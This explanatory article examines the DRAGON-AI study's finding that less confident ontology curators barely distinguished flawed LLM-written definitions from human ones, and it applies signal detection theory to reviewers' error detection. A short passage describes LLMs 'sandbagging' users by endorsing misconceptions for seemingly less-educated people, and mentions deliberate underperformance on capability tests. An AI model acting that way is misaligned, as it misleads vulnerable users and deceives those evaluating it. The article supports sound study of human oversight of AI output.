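# The "gaslighting effect": how expertise changes the detection of wrong AI-written definitions

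## Ontology definitions, their reviewers and the name of the effect

The "gaslighting effect" is an informal name that Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave to a pattern in how people rate AI-written definitions, reported in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*. Ontology editors and curators rated definitions from biomedical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of a field. Some definitions were written by humans and others by DRAGON-AI, a tool that drafts ontology entries with a large language model (LLM), and the reviewers didn't know which were which. They rated the AI's definitions lower than the human ones when they were confident in their own judgement, but about as highly when they were unsure.

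### What an ontology entry contains

An ontology gives each concept in a field an identifier, a name, links that software can follow to other concepts, and usually a definition in words. Biologists use ontologies so that laboratories labelling their data with the same term mean the same thing by it. The Gene Ontology covers what genes do, Mondo covers diseases, FoodOn covers food, and the Cell Ontology covers cell types.

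One Cell Ontology term that Toro and colleagues use as an illustration is the mitral cell, a nerve cell in the part of the brain that handles smell. Its entry looks roughly like this:

- **Label:** mitral cell (identifier CL:1001502)
- **Broader kind:** interneuron
- **Location:** the cell body sits in the mitral cell layer of the olfactory bulb
- **Textual definition** (paraphrased): a large nerve cell whose input branches meet the fibres of the smell receptor neurons in the olfactory bulb, and whose output fibre, the axon, runs on to the olfactory cortex

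Software uses the links to the broader kind and the location, so a search for data on interneurons can also return data on mitral cells. The textual definition is for people. According to *The role of ontologies in biological and biomedical research*, its purpose is to make the intended meaning of a term as precise as possible for whoever uses it.

Judging even this short entry takes some neuroscience. The Cell Ontology's entry for *interneuron* gives a broad sense, any neuron that is neither motor nor sensory, and a narrow one, a neuron whose axon stays within one brain region, unlike a projection neuron's. The mitral cell's axon leaves the olfactory bulb, and neuroscientists usually class the cell as a projection neuron, so the link to "interneuron" is correct only in the broad sense. The definition also uses "glutaminergic" where a specialist would expect "glutamatergic", since the cell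 signals with glutamate, not glutamine. Most readers outside the field would miss both points.

### Genus and differentia

Definitions in ontologies have a standard form, which goes back to Aristotle. The writer names the broader kind that a thing belongs to (the genus) and then what sets it apart within that kind (the differentia). The GO Wiki's *Guidelines for GO textual definitions*, written for Gene Ontology editors, summarize this as "An A that B". The OBO Foundry's *Principle* on textual definitions recommends the same form, where practical, for the many open biomedical ontologies in the Foundry.

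For example, the Human Phenotype Ontology (a vocabulary of the signs of disease) includes the term cystathioninuria. Toro and colleagues give its definition as "excretion of excessive amounts of cystathionine in the urine". Cystathionine is an amino acid that contains sulfur. The genus is excretion in the urine, and the differentia is that the substance is cystathionine and there is too much of it. Strictly, the genus should be a parent term from the ontology. A listing at Helmholtz Munich puts cystathioninuria directly under aminoaciduria, an excess of amino acids in the urine, and also under abnormalities of sulfur amino acid metabolism. A stricter definition would therefore be "an aminoaciduria in which the amino acid is cystathionine", though either wording is adequate.

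According to the GO Wiki, the genus and differentia together should be necessary and sufficient, meaning that the definition fits everything that belongs under the term and nothing else. Without the word "excessive", the definition of cystathioninuria would cover anyone with a trace of cystathionine in their urine. If "urine" were changed to "blood", it would describe a different finding. Both altered definitions would still read well and have a genus and differentia, so a reviewer who knows nothing about metabolism could check their form but would need some knowledge of it to check their content.

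### Who writes definitions and who checks them

Editors maintain an ontology, and curators read papers and datasets and label them with its terms. Subject specialists request new terms and comment on drafts, mostly through GitHub, a site where software projects track their work. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 135 people have made requests to the Cell Ontology and 42 have contributed edits. Anyone requesting a new term fills in a form with a preferred label, synonyms, the anatomical structure the cell is part of, and a proposed definition with a reference.

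Tan and colleagues note that expert biologists may lack the technical skill to edit an ontology, while the editors may be less well versed in the particular biology. The Cell Ontology had 2,874 terms in early 2025, covering cells from the immune system to the retina, and no editor is a specialist in all of them. Editors will therefore often check definitions somewhat outside their own subject, and Toro and colleagues found that reviewers in this position were the most lenient towards the AI.

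LLMs are now a routine part of this work. Tan and colleagues describe editors pasting a standard prompt into Perplexity Pro, a commercial AI search service. The prompt includes instructions on form and length and one sample definition, of a tuft cell in the pancreatic duct. Editors may run it several times to get a better draft. They then check the draft's assertions against the references it cites, cut whatever the references don't support, and rewrite the rest to the ontology's standards. Editors of the Gene Ontology and of Uberon, an anatomy ontology, also use AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude to automate some edits and reviews. Tan and colleagues still call expert review essential, citing the DRAGON-AI finding as their evidence.

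### How a wrong definition spreads

An ontology identifier stands for a definition more than for a name. The GO Wiki gives a toy example. Editors keep the identifier if they rename "mouse" to "Mus musculus" and still mean the small furry mammal. But if they decide that "mouse" should mean a piece of computer equipment, they must retire the old identifier and issue a new one, although the name hasn't changed. Everyone who has labelled data with an identifier is therefore committed to its definition, whether or not they read it closely. This means a mistake in an ontology definition goes further than one in an ordinary glossary, which misleads whoever looks the word up.

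Curators who read a term's textual definition closely can still make mistakes. Many terms have both a textual definition, which people mostly rely on to classify things, and a logical definition, which is the only one reasoning software uses. The OBO Foundry warns that a mismatch between the two can lead curators to create incorrect annotations. A false textual definition can lead to the same mistake even without a mismatch.

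A misleading definition can affect many people. Several major collections of single-cell data, among them the Human Cell Atlas and CELLxGENE, require contributors to label cell types with Cell Ontology identifiers. CELLxGENE has a page on human T cells that pools data labelled with more than 60 different T cell terms. If the definition of one of those terms misled curators, they would file cells under the wrong type, and researchers using the pooled data would inherit the error. Some software also uses the wording directly. OnClass, which labels cells automatically, uses similarities between the texts of definitions to recognise cell types missing from its training data. Repair is disruptive too. The GO Wiki advises editors to be conservative about retiring terms, since each retirement disturbs existing annotations, other ontologies and the stability of published analyses.

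Wording is also copied from one vocabulary to another. The mitral cell definition cites a term from a different ontology as its source, "abnormal mitral cell morphology", which RIKEN's *RDF of MGI data* attaches to lines of mice with mutations in genes such as *Dlx5* and *Tbr1*. The Cell Ontology's *mitral cell* entry, as displayed by the zebrafish database ZFIN, has the same sentence with "glutaminergic" intact. The interneuron definition ends in the code "A08.663.358", which looks like a catalogue number from MeSH, the National Library of Medicine's thesaurus of medical subjects. The MeSH definition of interneurons is almost word for word the same, and one of the numbers MeSH gives them is A08.675.358. Most likely somebody copied the number along with the text. The stray number is harmless, but a wrong location or function would have been copied just as easily.

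AI drafting adds another way for flaws to spread between definitions. Given a new label such as "hydroxyprolinuria", DRAGON-AI searches the ontology for the most similar existing terms, ten by default, and puts them into the LLM's prompt as examples. Cystathioninuria would be one of them. The designers chose this method to keep new entries in the house style and steer the LLM towards parent terms that exist, but it also lets a flawed definition serve as a model for the next one. Toro and colleagues acknowledge that old "legacy" terms may be poor examples, and they plan to let users favour newer ones. They don't report how often a flaw passes from an example into a draft, so this is only a reasonable worry for now. If it does happen, a lenient reviewer makes it worse, because every approved draft can become an example in later prompts.

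### Why "gaslighting"

In ordinary use, gaslighting is deliberate manipulation that makes people doubt their own judgement. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to persuade his wife that she is going mad. It also implies that the victim's judgement was sound to begin with.

Toro and colleagues use the term "gaslighting" more loosely. They write that evaluators with lower confidence in a domain were more likely to accept a generated definition "on face value, even if incorrect", and they informally call this the gaslighting effect. They add that a number of evaluators had remarked on feeling "gaslit" by the AI. Nothing in the study shows that the LLM intended to mislead them. It was given a partly filled entry to complete, and it produced text in the style of the examples, some of it wrong.

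The name "gaslighting effect" suits the evaluators' remarks better than it suits their ratings. Someone who feels gaslit has noticed that something is off and wonders whether the fault is their own, while someone who accepts a flawed definition at face value hasn't noticed a problem. Toro and colleagues don't report how confident the evaluators who complained were, so the remarks may well have come from people who caught the errors. "Over-acceptance", the approval of wrong outputs that a reviewer should have rejected or corrected, describes the worry more closely. The pattern isn't a plain case of automation bias (following an automated suggestion despite evidence against it), because the evaluators didn't know which definitions were automated.

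### The comparison with sandbagging

Toro and colleagues liken their effect to LLMs "sandbagging" their users, citing Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). Bowman uses the word for models' tendency to endorse common misconceptions more often when the user seems less educated. (In AI safety, "sandbagging" now more often means that a model underperforms on purpose in a test of its abilities.) The idea of sandbagging users came from experiments that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. They put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and compared the answers.

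It is unclear how general that behaviour is. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that some users do get worse answers, but it also lists weaknesses in the 2022 test: a single dataset, only explicit statements of education, no publicly available models and no baseline score. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried both kinds of biography on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with 750 reasoning tasks. Average accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography and was very slightly higher with the "uneducated" prompts than with the "educated" ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, a model could do equally well on reasoning tasks for every user and still go along with a misconception when the user seems likely to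 hold it.

DRAGON-AI's definitions could not have varied with the reader, because the prompt contained only the partial entry, the retrieved examples and an instruction. The team generated all the definitions and pooled them with the human ones before giving them to evaluators, with at least two for each ontology. The difference between lenient and strict ratings therefore came from the evaluators, either from who they were or from how well they knew the particular term. Developers have to change a model that gives worse answers to people who seem uneducated, but if everyone gets the same flawed definition and only some readers see the flaw, changing who reviews it and how would help too, as would a better model.

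## The DRAGON-AI study and what it measured

The evidence that unsure reviewers go easier on AI definitions comes from one plot in a much larger evaluation. Toro and colleagues posted their preprint in December 2023 and published the paper in October 2024. They mainly wanted to know whether an LLM could fill in the missing parts of an ontology entry well enough to save editors time. They tested DRAGON-AI on links to other terms, on textual definitions and on logical definitions. Only the textual definitions went to the panel of human raters, so the finding about confidence concerns those alone. (They graded the links mostly by comparing them with the existing ontology, which counted some correct links as wrong because the ontology lacked them.)

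### From a label to a definition

DRAGON-AI's way of putting similar terms into the prompt as examples is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. When an editor enters the label "hydroxyprolinuria" (an excess of the amino acid hydroxyproline in the urine), the process goes like this:

1. The software has already converted every existing term into a list of numbers (an embedding), using an OpenAI model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It converts the new label too and finds the terms with the closest lists.
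2. It re-ranks the results for variety. The closest matches may all be other substances in body fluids, so the re-ranking makes room for the chemical hydroxyproline itself, which has an entry in the chemical ontology ChEBI.
3. It writes each retrieved term into the prompt as a worked example, with the bare label as input and the finished definition and links as output.
4. It adds the new label, with an instruction to complete the entry in the same format.
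5. The LLM returns an entry, and the software deletes any link to a term that doesn't exist.

The team also replaced numeric identifiers with readable names, such as "MitralCell" for CL:1001502, because LLMs tend to make up identifiers.

In the definition test, Toro and colleagues hid the existing definition but gave the LLM the term's label, its links to other terms and its logical definition, if it had one. For a term like cystathioninuria, the LLM would already be told that it is a kind of aminoaciduria and would only have to add what sets it apart. An editor with a request for a new term has to work out the broader kind as well, so the test was somewhat easier than the real job.

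### The test terms and the three models

The team took the newest terms from ten ontologies, 50 from each except Uberon, which had only 40 suitable ones. They collected ratings of definitions for the 440 terms from nine of these ontologies, leaving out the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations because of their evaluators' expertise.

The DRAGON-AI study used new terms because LLMs have effectively memorised most public biomedical ontologies and can simply repeat definitions from their training data. The training data of the two OpenAI models ended in September 2021, and most of the test terms date from after November 2022. The Environment Ontology is an exception, with its oldest test term dating from May 2021. The third model's training data ran to February 2023, so it could have included some of the test definitions from several ontologies, but the model still came last.

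That third model was nous-hermes-13b, an open model derived from Meta's LLaMA, which the team ran on an Apple computer. The other two were the June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. All three are far weaker than current models, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. Each term had four definitions, one from each model and one written by a human, for a total of 1,760, not counting some extra variants the team tried.

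### What the evaluators did

Twenty-four ontology editors and curators rated the definitions without knowing their source. Each got a separate spreadsheet, and none saw the others' ratings until they had finished. They gave up to three scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with 3 meaning acceptable:

- **Accuracy:** whether the definition is biologically accurate.
- **Consistency:** whether its structure and content match the ontology's other definitions and its style guide. This score was optional.
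- **Overall score:** how useful the definition is, all things considered. Evaluators could reuse their accuracy score here.

They could also add a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and there was a column for notes.

Evaluators rated their confidence in each judgement separately, so the same curator could put 5 beside a definition of a liver cell and 2 beside one of a neuron. Phrases such as "less confident evaluators" are therefore shorthand for "ratings that evaluators were less sure of". This shorthand would be inaccurate if most people's confidence varied a lot from term to term.

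Nobody independently established which of the 1,760 definitions contained a false statement, and the evaluators were also not asked to approve or reject any of them. An accuracy score records one curator's opinion, so if two curators gave the same definition a 5 and a 2, the data could not show which was right.

Toro and colleagues measured agreement between evaluators using intraclass correlations, which were 0.80 for accuracy, 0.74 for consistency and 0.77 for the overall score. They describe this agreement as moderate to good. They first removed ratings below a minimum confidence level, which they don't specify, so the figures may leave out some of the unsure ratings, which matter most for the gaslighting effect.

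### The scores

The human definitions came first on all three measures:

| Source of definition | Accuracy | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 4.33 | 4.13 | 4.07 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| gpt-4 | 3.97 | 3.69 | 3.57 |
| nous-hermes-13b | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.39 |
| **Gap, human minus gpt-3.5-turbo** | **0.27** | **0.40** | **0.44** |

The gaps between human and AI definitions are statistically significant, as are those between the open model and the two OpenAI models, but gpt-3.5-turbo's small lead over gpt-4 is not. Every average is above 3, so even the weakest model's definitions were acceptable on average by the evaluators' scale.

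Toro and colleagues report average scores but no count of the definitions that evaluators thought were false, so the 0.27 gap in accuracy could have arisen in different ways. Every AI definition could be about a quarter of a point worse than its human counterpart, or nine in ten could score exactly the same as the human ones while the tenth scores 2.7 points lower. The second case is much more worrying for an ontology, because one definition in ten would be badly wrong and a reviewer would have to find it among nine good ones.

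The comparison is also a little unfair to the AI because the human definitions had already been edited and publicly released, while the AI definitions were first drafts. Even so, the human definitions averaged 4.33 out of 5 for accuracy, so the evaluators either found fault with some of them or were reluctant to give full marks.

For the Cell Ontology, Uberon and the Environment Ontology, the team also let DRAGON-AI retrieve discussions from GitHub. This raised the accuracy score of gpt-4's definitions from 4.04 to 4.24, halving the gap with the human definitions, which scored 4.44. The gap in overall score fell from 0.55 to 0.35. Some of this improvement may come from human work, because the official definition may be based on one proposed in those discussions.

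The team also compared the AI definitions with the human ones automatically, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The three models scored between 0.916 and 0.923, where 1 would be a perfect match, and definitions picked at random from the ontologies scored 0.838. The models are almost indistinguishable by this measure, although the evaluators rated the open model clearly lower. This isn't surprising, because changing "urine" to "blood" in the definition of cystathioninuria would make it wrong but leave nearly all of the text matching. Similarity to a good definition is therefore weak evidence that a definition is right, so the study depends on its human ratings.

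### Flaws of form and flaws of fact

Accuracy has the smallest of the three gaps, which suggests that much of what the evaluators disliked about the AI's definitions wasn't factual. Their notes point the same way. The supplement to the paper, *Additional analyses of DRAGON-AI results, and summary of evaluations*, lists six patterns in them:

- Definitions departed from the genus and differentia form, for example by leaving out the genus or by starting with the term itself.
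- They were too long or too technical.
- They were circular, using the term to define the term.
- They left out something in the label, such as "raw" in the name of a food.
- They didn't match the style of existing definitions in matters such as capitals, tense and plurals.
- They got the biology wrong, for example by describing a structure or a molecular process incorrectly or too narrowly.

Only the last flaw is clearly about facts. The fourth is borderline, because a definition of a raw food that omits "raw" wrongly includes the cooked version. A reader with no training in food science could catch this by comparing the definition with the label. Anyone who knows the style guide can see most of the other flaws.

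This list is a rough guide at best. Toro and colleagues produced it by giving all the notes to Claude and printed the answer unedited. It doesn't show how many notes fit each pattern, or separate notes on AI definitions from notes on human ones.

A side experiment in the same supplement gives firmer, quantitative evidence. The team first had the LLM describe the term from its own knowledge, then added that description to the prompt along with the retrieved examples. Evaluators rated gpt-4's definitions as more accurate with this method (4.10, up from 3.95), but less consistent (3.07, down from 3.66) and worse overall (3.24, down from 3.54). The changes for gpt-3.5-turbo were in the same directions but smaller. Presumably the extra background made the definitions longer and less like their neighbours in the ontology.

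Evaluators sometimes gave a definition a lower overall score even though they thought it was more accurate. This matters for the gaslighting effect because a low overall score from a confident evaluator doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator caught an error. Years of applying the style guide may make an experienced Cell Ontology editor both sure of a rating and harsh about wordiness.

### The correlation with confidence

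Toro and colleagues expected the gap between human and AI definitions to shrink as confidence fell, because they reasoned that a less confident evaluator would be worse at telling a good definition from a plausible but flawed one. They plotted the gap between the human definitions and the best model's definitions against the confidence rating. At the lowest confidence, evaluators did not distinguish between the two sources, and the gap grew as confidence rose. Toro and colleagues report a highly significant Pearson correlation of 0.973, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

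How much weight that number can bear depends on how many points there are, and the text of the paper doesn't say. Confidence had five levels, so the natural reading is one average gap per level, or five points. In that case the usual test gives

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.973 × √3 / √(1 − 0.947) ≈ 7.3

with 3 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.005. That is significant, as the team say. But five points can't pin down the strength of a correlation. The standard method for a confidence interval converts r to z = artanh(0.973) ≈ 2.15, which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) ≈ 0.71. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 0.998. The true relationship could be nearly perfect or only fairly strong.

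Even this interval is probably too generous, since it treats the five averages as equally reliable. The finding of no distinction between human and AI definitions comes from the lowest confidence level, and the average there rests on few ratings if evaluators seldom chose that level.

The correlation of 0.973 between confidence and harshness towards the AI also sounds more impressive than it is because it describes averages. Individual ratings scatter widely, and averaging removes the scatter, so the correlation in single ratings would almost certainly be much lower. Nobody could use the 0.973 figure to predict how one unsure curator will rate one definition.

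A correlation also doesn't show how large the gaps are. If the gaps at confidence levels 1 to 5 were 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 (invented numbers), the correlation would be 0.973. If every gap were ten times smaller, the most confident evaluators would score the two sources only 0.05 points apart, but the correlation would still be 0.973. The average gap of up to 0.44 shows that the real effect isn't that tiny, but the slope of the line would be more useful than the correlation.

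### From "less confident" to "accepts incorrect definitions"

Toro and colleagues' discussion of the result goes beyond what the plot shows. They write that "novice editors are more likely to be 'tricked' by the AI", and that less confident evaluators were more likely to accept a definition even if it was incorrect. In the conclusion, they write that more experienced evaluators tend to see a bigger difference between human and AI definitions. These interpretations involve two separate inferences, that less confident evaluators are less experienced and that evaluators who see little difference between human and AI definitions are accepting errors.

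**Confidence and experience.** The team report no analysis by years of experience, training or subject. All 24 evaluators were ontology editors or curators, so there may have been no true novices among them. Evaluators also rated their own confidence, and some experts admit doubt more readily than others. The ratings probably track domain expertise to some extent, since people likely felt surer about subjects they knew, but other factors could have produced the same plot.

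The most serious of these is that evaluators' confidence may have depended on the score they gave. They rated how sure they were of a score, presumably after choosing it. A curator who notices that a definition puts a cell in the wrong organ will give it a 1 and feel certain. One who finds nothing wrong may give a definition a 4 and wonder whether they have missed something. Confidence would then reflect how obvious a flaw was. Low scores for bad definitions would come with high confidence, and the gap would grow with confidence even if all the evaluators had the same expertise.

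Familiarity with the human definitions could also contribute. The test terms were recent additions, and the team recruited evaluators from the community that maintains these ontologies. Some evaluators may have recognised a definition they had read, discussed or written. They would have been confident about those terms and tended to prefer the wording they knew. Hiding the source doesn't prevent this, and Toro and colleagues don't report whether it happened.

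Finally, evaluators may have given their confident and unsure ratings to different kinds of definitions. The Ontology of Biological Attributes builds many of its terms from templates, and an LLM that has seen ten examples of a template should be able to write another about as well as a person can. If evaluators were less confident when rating ontologies like that one, the gap at low confidence would be small because the AI-written and human-written definitions differed little in quality.

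**From a small gap to accepting errors.** The gap is a difference between two averages, and it can close from either side. These invented scores show the problem:

| Reviewers | Human definitions | AI definitions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Unsure and easily satisfied | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Unsure and hedging | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

The reviewers in the second row fit the description of the gaslighting effect. They give flawed AI definitions the high marks that good ones deserve. Those in the third row haven't been taken in by anything. They can't tell whether a definition is right, so they give everything a middling score, and the gap closes mainly because the *human* definitions lose marks. Either group would produce the pattern that Toro and colleagues describe. (Researchers who study error detection keep these apart by measuring how well a reviewer tells wrong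 from right separately from how readily the reviewer objects.)

According to the AI-written summary of the notes, evaluators sometimes remarked that they would need to do more research to confirm a definition. An evaluator who wrote this wasn't accepting the definition at face value, whatever score they gave it.

Reviewers who are hedging and reviewers who are easily satisfied might let through the same errors, since a 3 means "acceptable" and an editor with a long queue may well publish a definition with that score. But the two groups need different remedies. A button that passes the definition to a specialist might be enough for reviewers who are hedging, because they already know they can't judge it, but easily satisfied reviewers would never press it.

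The public ratings can answer this question. The Monarch Initiative, a biomedical data group whose members include Toro's co-author Chris Mungall, hosts the evaluation dataset of about 7,900 rows on Hugging Face. Averaging the scores for human-written and AI-written definitions separately at each confidence level would show which of them changes with confidence. A better test would compare ratings of the *same* definition by a confident evaluator and an unsure one, which is possible because every ontology had at least two evaluators. That would rule out the possibility that unsure evaluators were looking at easier terms, and using only accuracy scores would remove most of the complaints about style. To find out who was right, somebody would still have to check a sample of the definitions against the literature.

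So far, the result supports only the modest claim that these curators distinguished less between AI and human definitions when they were less sure of a rating. Missed errors are plausibly part of the reason, though the study didn't measure how many errors anyone missed. Some evaluators complained of feeling "gaslit", which suggests that the AI's mistakes were hard to be sure about.

### How the Cell Ontology team used the finding

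The version of the finding that has reached editors is stronger than what Toro and colleagues measured, which was confidence. In June 2025, Tan and colleagues argued that expert review remains essential because users with "lower domain expertise" are more likely to accept a wrong definition at face value. Their paper isn't independent support for the effect, since it contains no new ratings and shares eight authors with the earlier one, including Toro and Mungall.

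The policy doesn't depend much on the finding, since checking an AI draft against its references is sensible however confident an editor feels. Tan and colleagues say they are still exploring DRAGON-AI, and that its output needs significant manual editing before it can be used in routine work.

House style has also changed. Evaluators in the DRAGON-AI study often asked for shorter definitions, according to the summary of their notes. Cell Ontology editors now use a standard prompt to request 80 to 120 words with supporting references, two or three times the length of the mitral cell definition. Some of the features that lowered the AI's scores in 2023 might therefore be acceptable today.

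Over-acceptance would do more harm with the longer descriptions of cell types that the Cell Ontology now includes alongside definitions. An LLM wrote these descriptions for CellGuide, the reference section of CELLxGENE. Experts review them for CellGuide, and then the ontology's editors review them again. The editors reject a description only if it contains clear errors, or if the term is very general and the text merely lists its subtypes. An editor who isn't sure of the biology has no clear error to point to, so the description goes in by default.

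## How error detection is measured

The catch rate is the share of wrong definitions that a reviewer rejects. It doesn't distinguish between a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with a definition and one who thought something looked odd but approved it anyway. It also leaves out how the reviewer treats correct definitions, so someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

Psychologists can measure error detection with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception, for example to whether people could hear a faint tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that it applies wherever people must tell two kinds of thing apart, such as guilty and innocent defendants or faulty and sound goods. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how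 people detect errors in the output of AI systems.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's decision about a definition can turn out in four ways:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Definition is correct** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The theory assumes that every definition arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong definitions arouse more suspicion on average, but a correct definition full of strange terminology can look worse than a wrong one that reads smoothly. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the reviewer has to become better at telling wrong definitions from correct ones.

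Two measures keep these apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct definitions arouse, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart at all. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A high c means that the reviewer needs a lot of suspicion before objecting, and so is lenient. (Confusingly, psychologists call this a "conservative" criterion.)

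### Two reviewers with the same catch rate

Suppose that Ana and Ben each catch 44% of wrong definitions. Ana also objects to 10% of the correct ones, but Ben objects to only 1% of them. Since z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.01) is about −2.33, their scores are:

- **Ana:** d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.13 and c = ½(0.15 + 1.28) ≈ 0.72
- **Ben:** d′ = −0.15 + 2.33 ≈ 2.18 and c = ½(0.15 + 2.33) ≈ 1.24

Ben is much better than Ana at telling wrong definitions from right ones, and he misses as many errors as she does only because he so rarely flags a definition. If he flagged definitions more readily, until he was also flagging 10% of the correct ones, the theory predicts that he would catch about 81% of errors. Ana could also catch 81% by flagging more readily, but she would then flag about 41% of correct definitions. Training in the subject would help her more, because it could raise her d′.

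Researchers can check whether training has made people better at detecting errors or only more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so they might have just learned to answer "AI" more often. However, their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds apart, rose by 0.36, while their criterion, which measures bias toward one answer, changed by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The analysts had learned to spot signs of AI generation rather than a subject, but the same check would work for a course in neuroscience.

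The right remedy for missed errors depends on why people miss them. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they come to need more evidence before calling an item faulty, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see faults.

The prediction that Ben could catch 81% is rough because it assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for wrong and correct definitions. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. Wrong definitions probably vary more, since some are absurd and others have only one wrong word. Researchers can test the assumption by asking for graded ratings instead of a yes or no, because each point on the scale can serve as a separate bar.

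### Base rates and the cost of mistakes

How useful a reviewer's objections are also depends on the base rate, the share of definitions that are wrong to begin with. If 100 out of 1,000 definitions are wrong, the results would be:

| | Ana | Ben | Ben with a lower bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 44 | 44 | 81 |
| Errors let through | 56 | 56 | 19 |
| Correct definitions flagged | 90 | 9 | 90 |

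Only a third of Ana's 134 objections are right. If 20 of the 1,000 definitions were wrong, she would catch about 9 and flag 98 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of her objections would be mistaken. Colleagues might reasonably stop listening to her, even though her d′ and c would be unchanged.

The best place for the bar depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula as part of a framework for testing how well people work with AI. Reviewers should object when what they see is at least β\* times as likely to come from a wrong definition as from a correct one, where

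β\* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [stakes on correct definitions / stakes on wrong ones]

When a definition is wrong, the stakes are the benefit of catching the error plus the harm of missing it, and when it is correct, they are the benefit of approving it plus the harm of a false alarm.

With 10% of definitions wrong, the first fraction is 9, so if the stakes were equal, Ana should object only to definitions that look very bad. She would then catch just 8% of errors. Her actual β is about 2.2, which is right if the stakes are four times higher for wrong definitions. Ben's β is about 15, which makes sense only if a needless objection matters more than a published error. That is hard to defend for an ontology, where a false alarm makes someone recheck the references and a missed error can mislead everyone who uses the term.

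When errors are rare, people also tend to need more evidence before they report one, whatever the stakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The researchers told them what proportion of each block was cancerous. When cancerous cells were rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

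A majority vote doesn't help when each person is more likely than not to miss an error, because the majority is then even more likely to miss it, as Epping and colleagues point out. In their data, groups of seven missed more of the rare cells than individuals did. Three independent reviewers who each catch 44% of errors would catch 0.44³ + 3 × 0.44² × 0.56, or about 41%, by majority vote. The group would also raise fewer false alarms, making it more lenient than its members.

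### Planted errors and the EduPanel study

To calculate a hit rate, researchers need to know which items are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves. Peh and colleagues first tried instructing an AI model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. These errors are of types common in machine-written summaries, namely claims that the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant content. They also include true but surprising statements, so that a candidate can't do well by objecting to anything unusual.

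d′ is also hard to estimate when there are few planted errors. Someone who catches three out of three has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives 3.5/4 = 0.875, but the resulting d′ is still very uncertain.

Ana's 44% and 10% come from a planted-error study in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a paper about an AI system of the same name that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. The team recruited 12 raters from universities in Taiwan, all with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. Dong, Lin and Lee call them experts, but the raters weren't specialists in every subject they rated, which ranged from Kepler's third law to cell division.

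The raters first scored 12 videos on ten dimensions without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned raters in the instructions that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the alterations. The analysis compared 26 of these planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh, with 80 AI scores that were within a point of the reference score.

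Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as an objection, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors, with a 10% false-alarm rate. They did better when the errors were larger:

| Size of planted error | Catch rate | d′ (using the 10% false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |

Dong and colleagues don't report d′, so the values in the table are calculated from their pooled rates and don't show differences between raters. They do report how often a planted error got less agreement than a correct score, using the whole agreement scale. This happened 77% of the time, close to the 79% expected from a d′ of 1.13.

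These figures may not apply directly to ontology definitions. The planted errors were misleading scores, often on matters of taste, and the raters' own blind scores agreed only moderately. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, although the 77% figure barely changed when the team used averages of the raters' blind scores instead. About a quarter of the AI scores in the analysis were planted errors, and the catch rate could well be lower in ordinary review if errors are rarer there.

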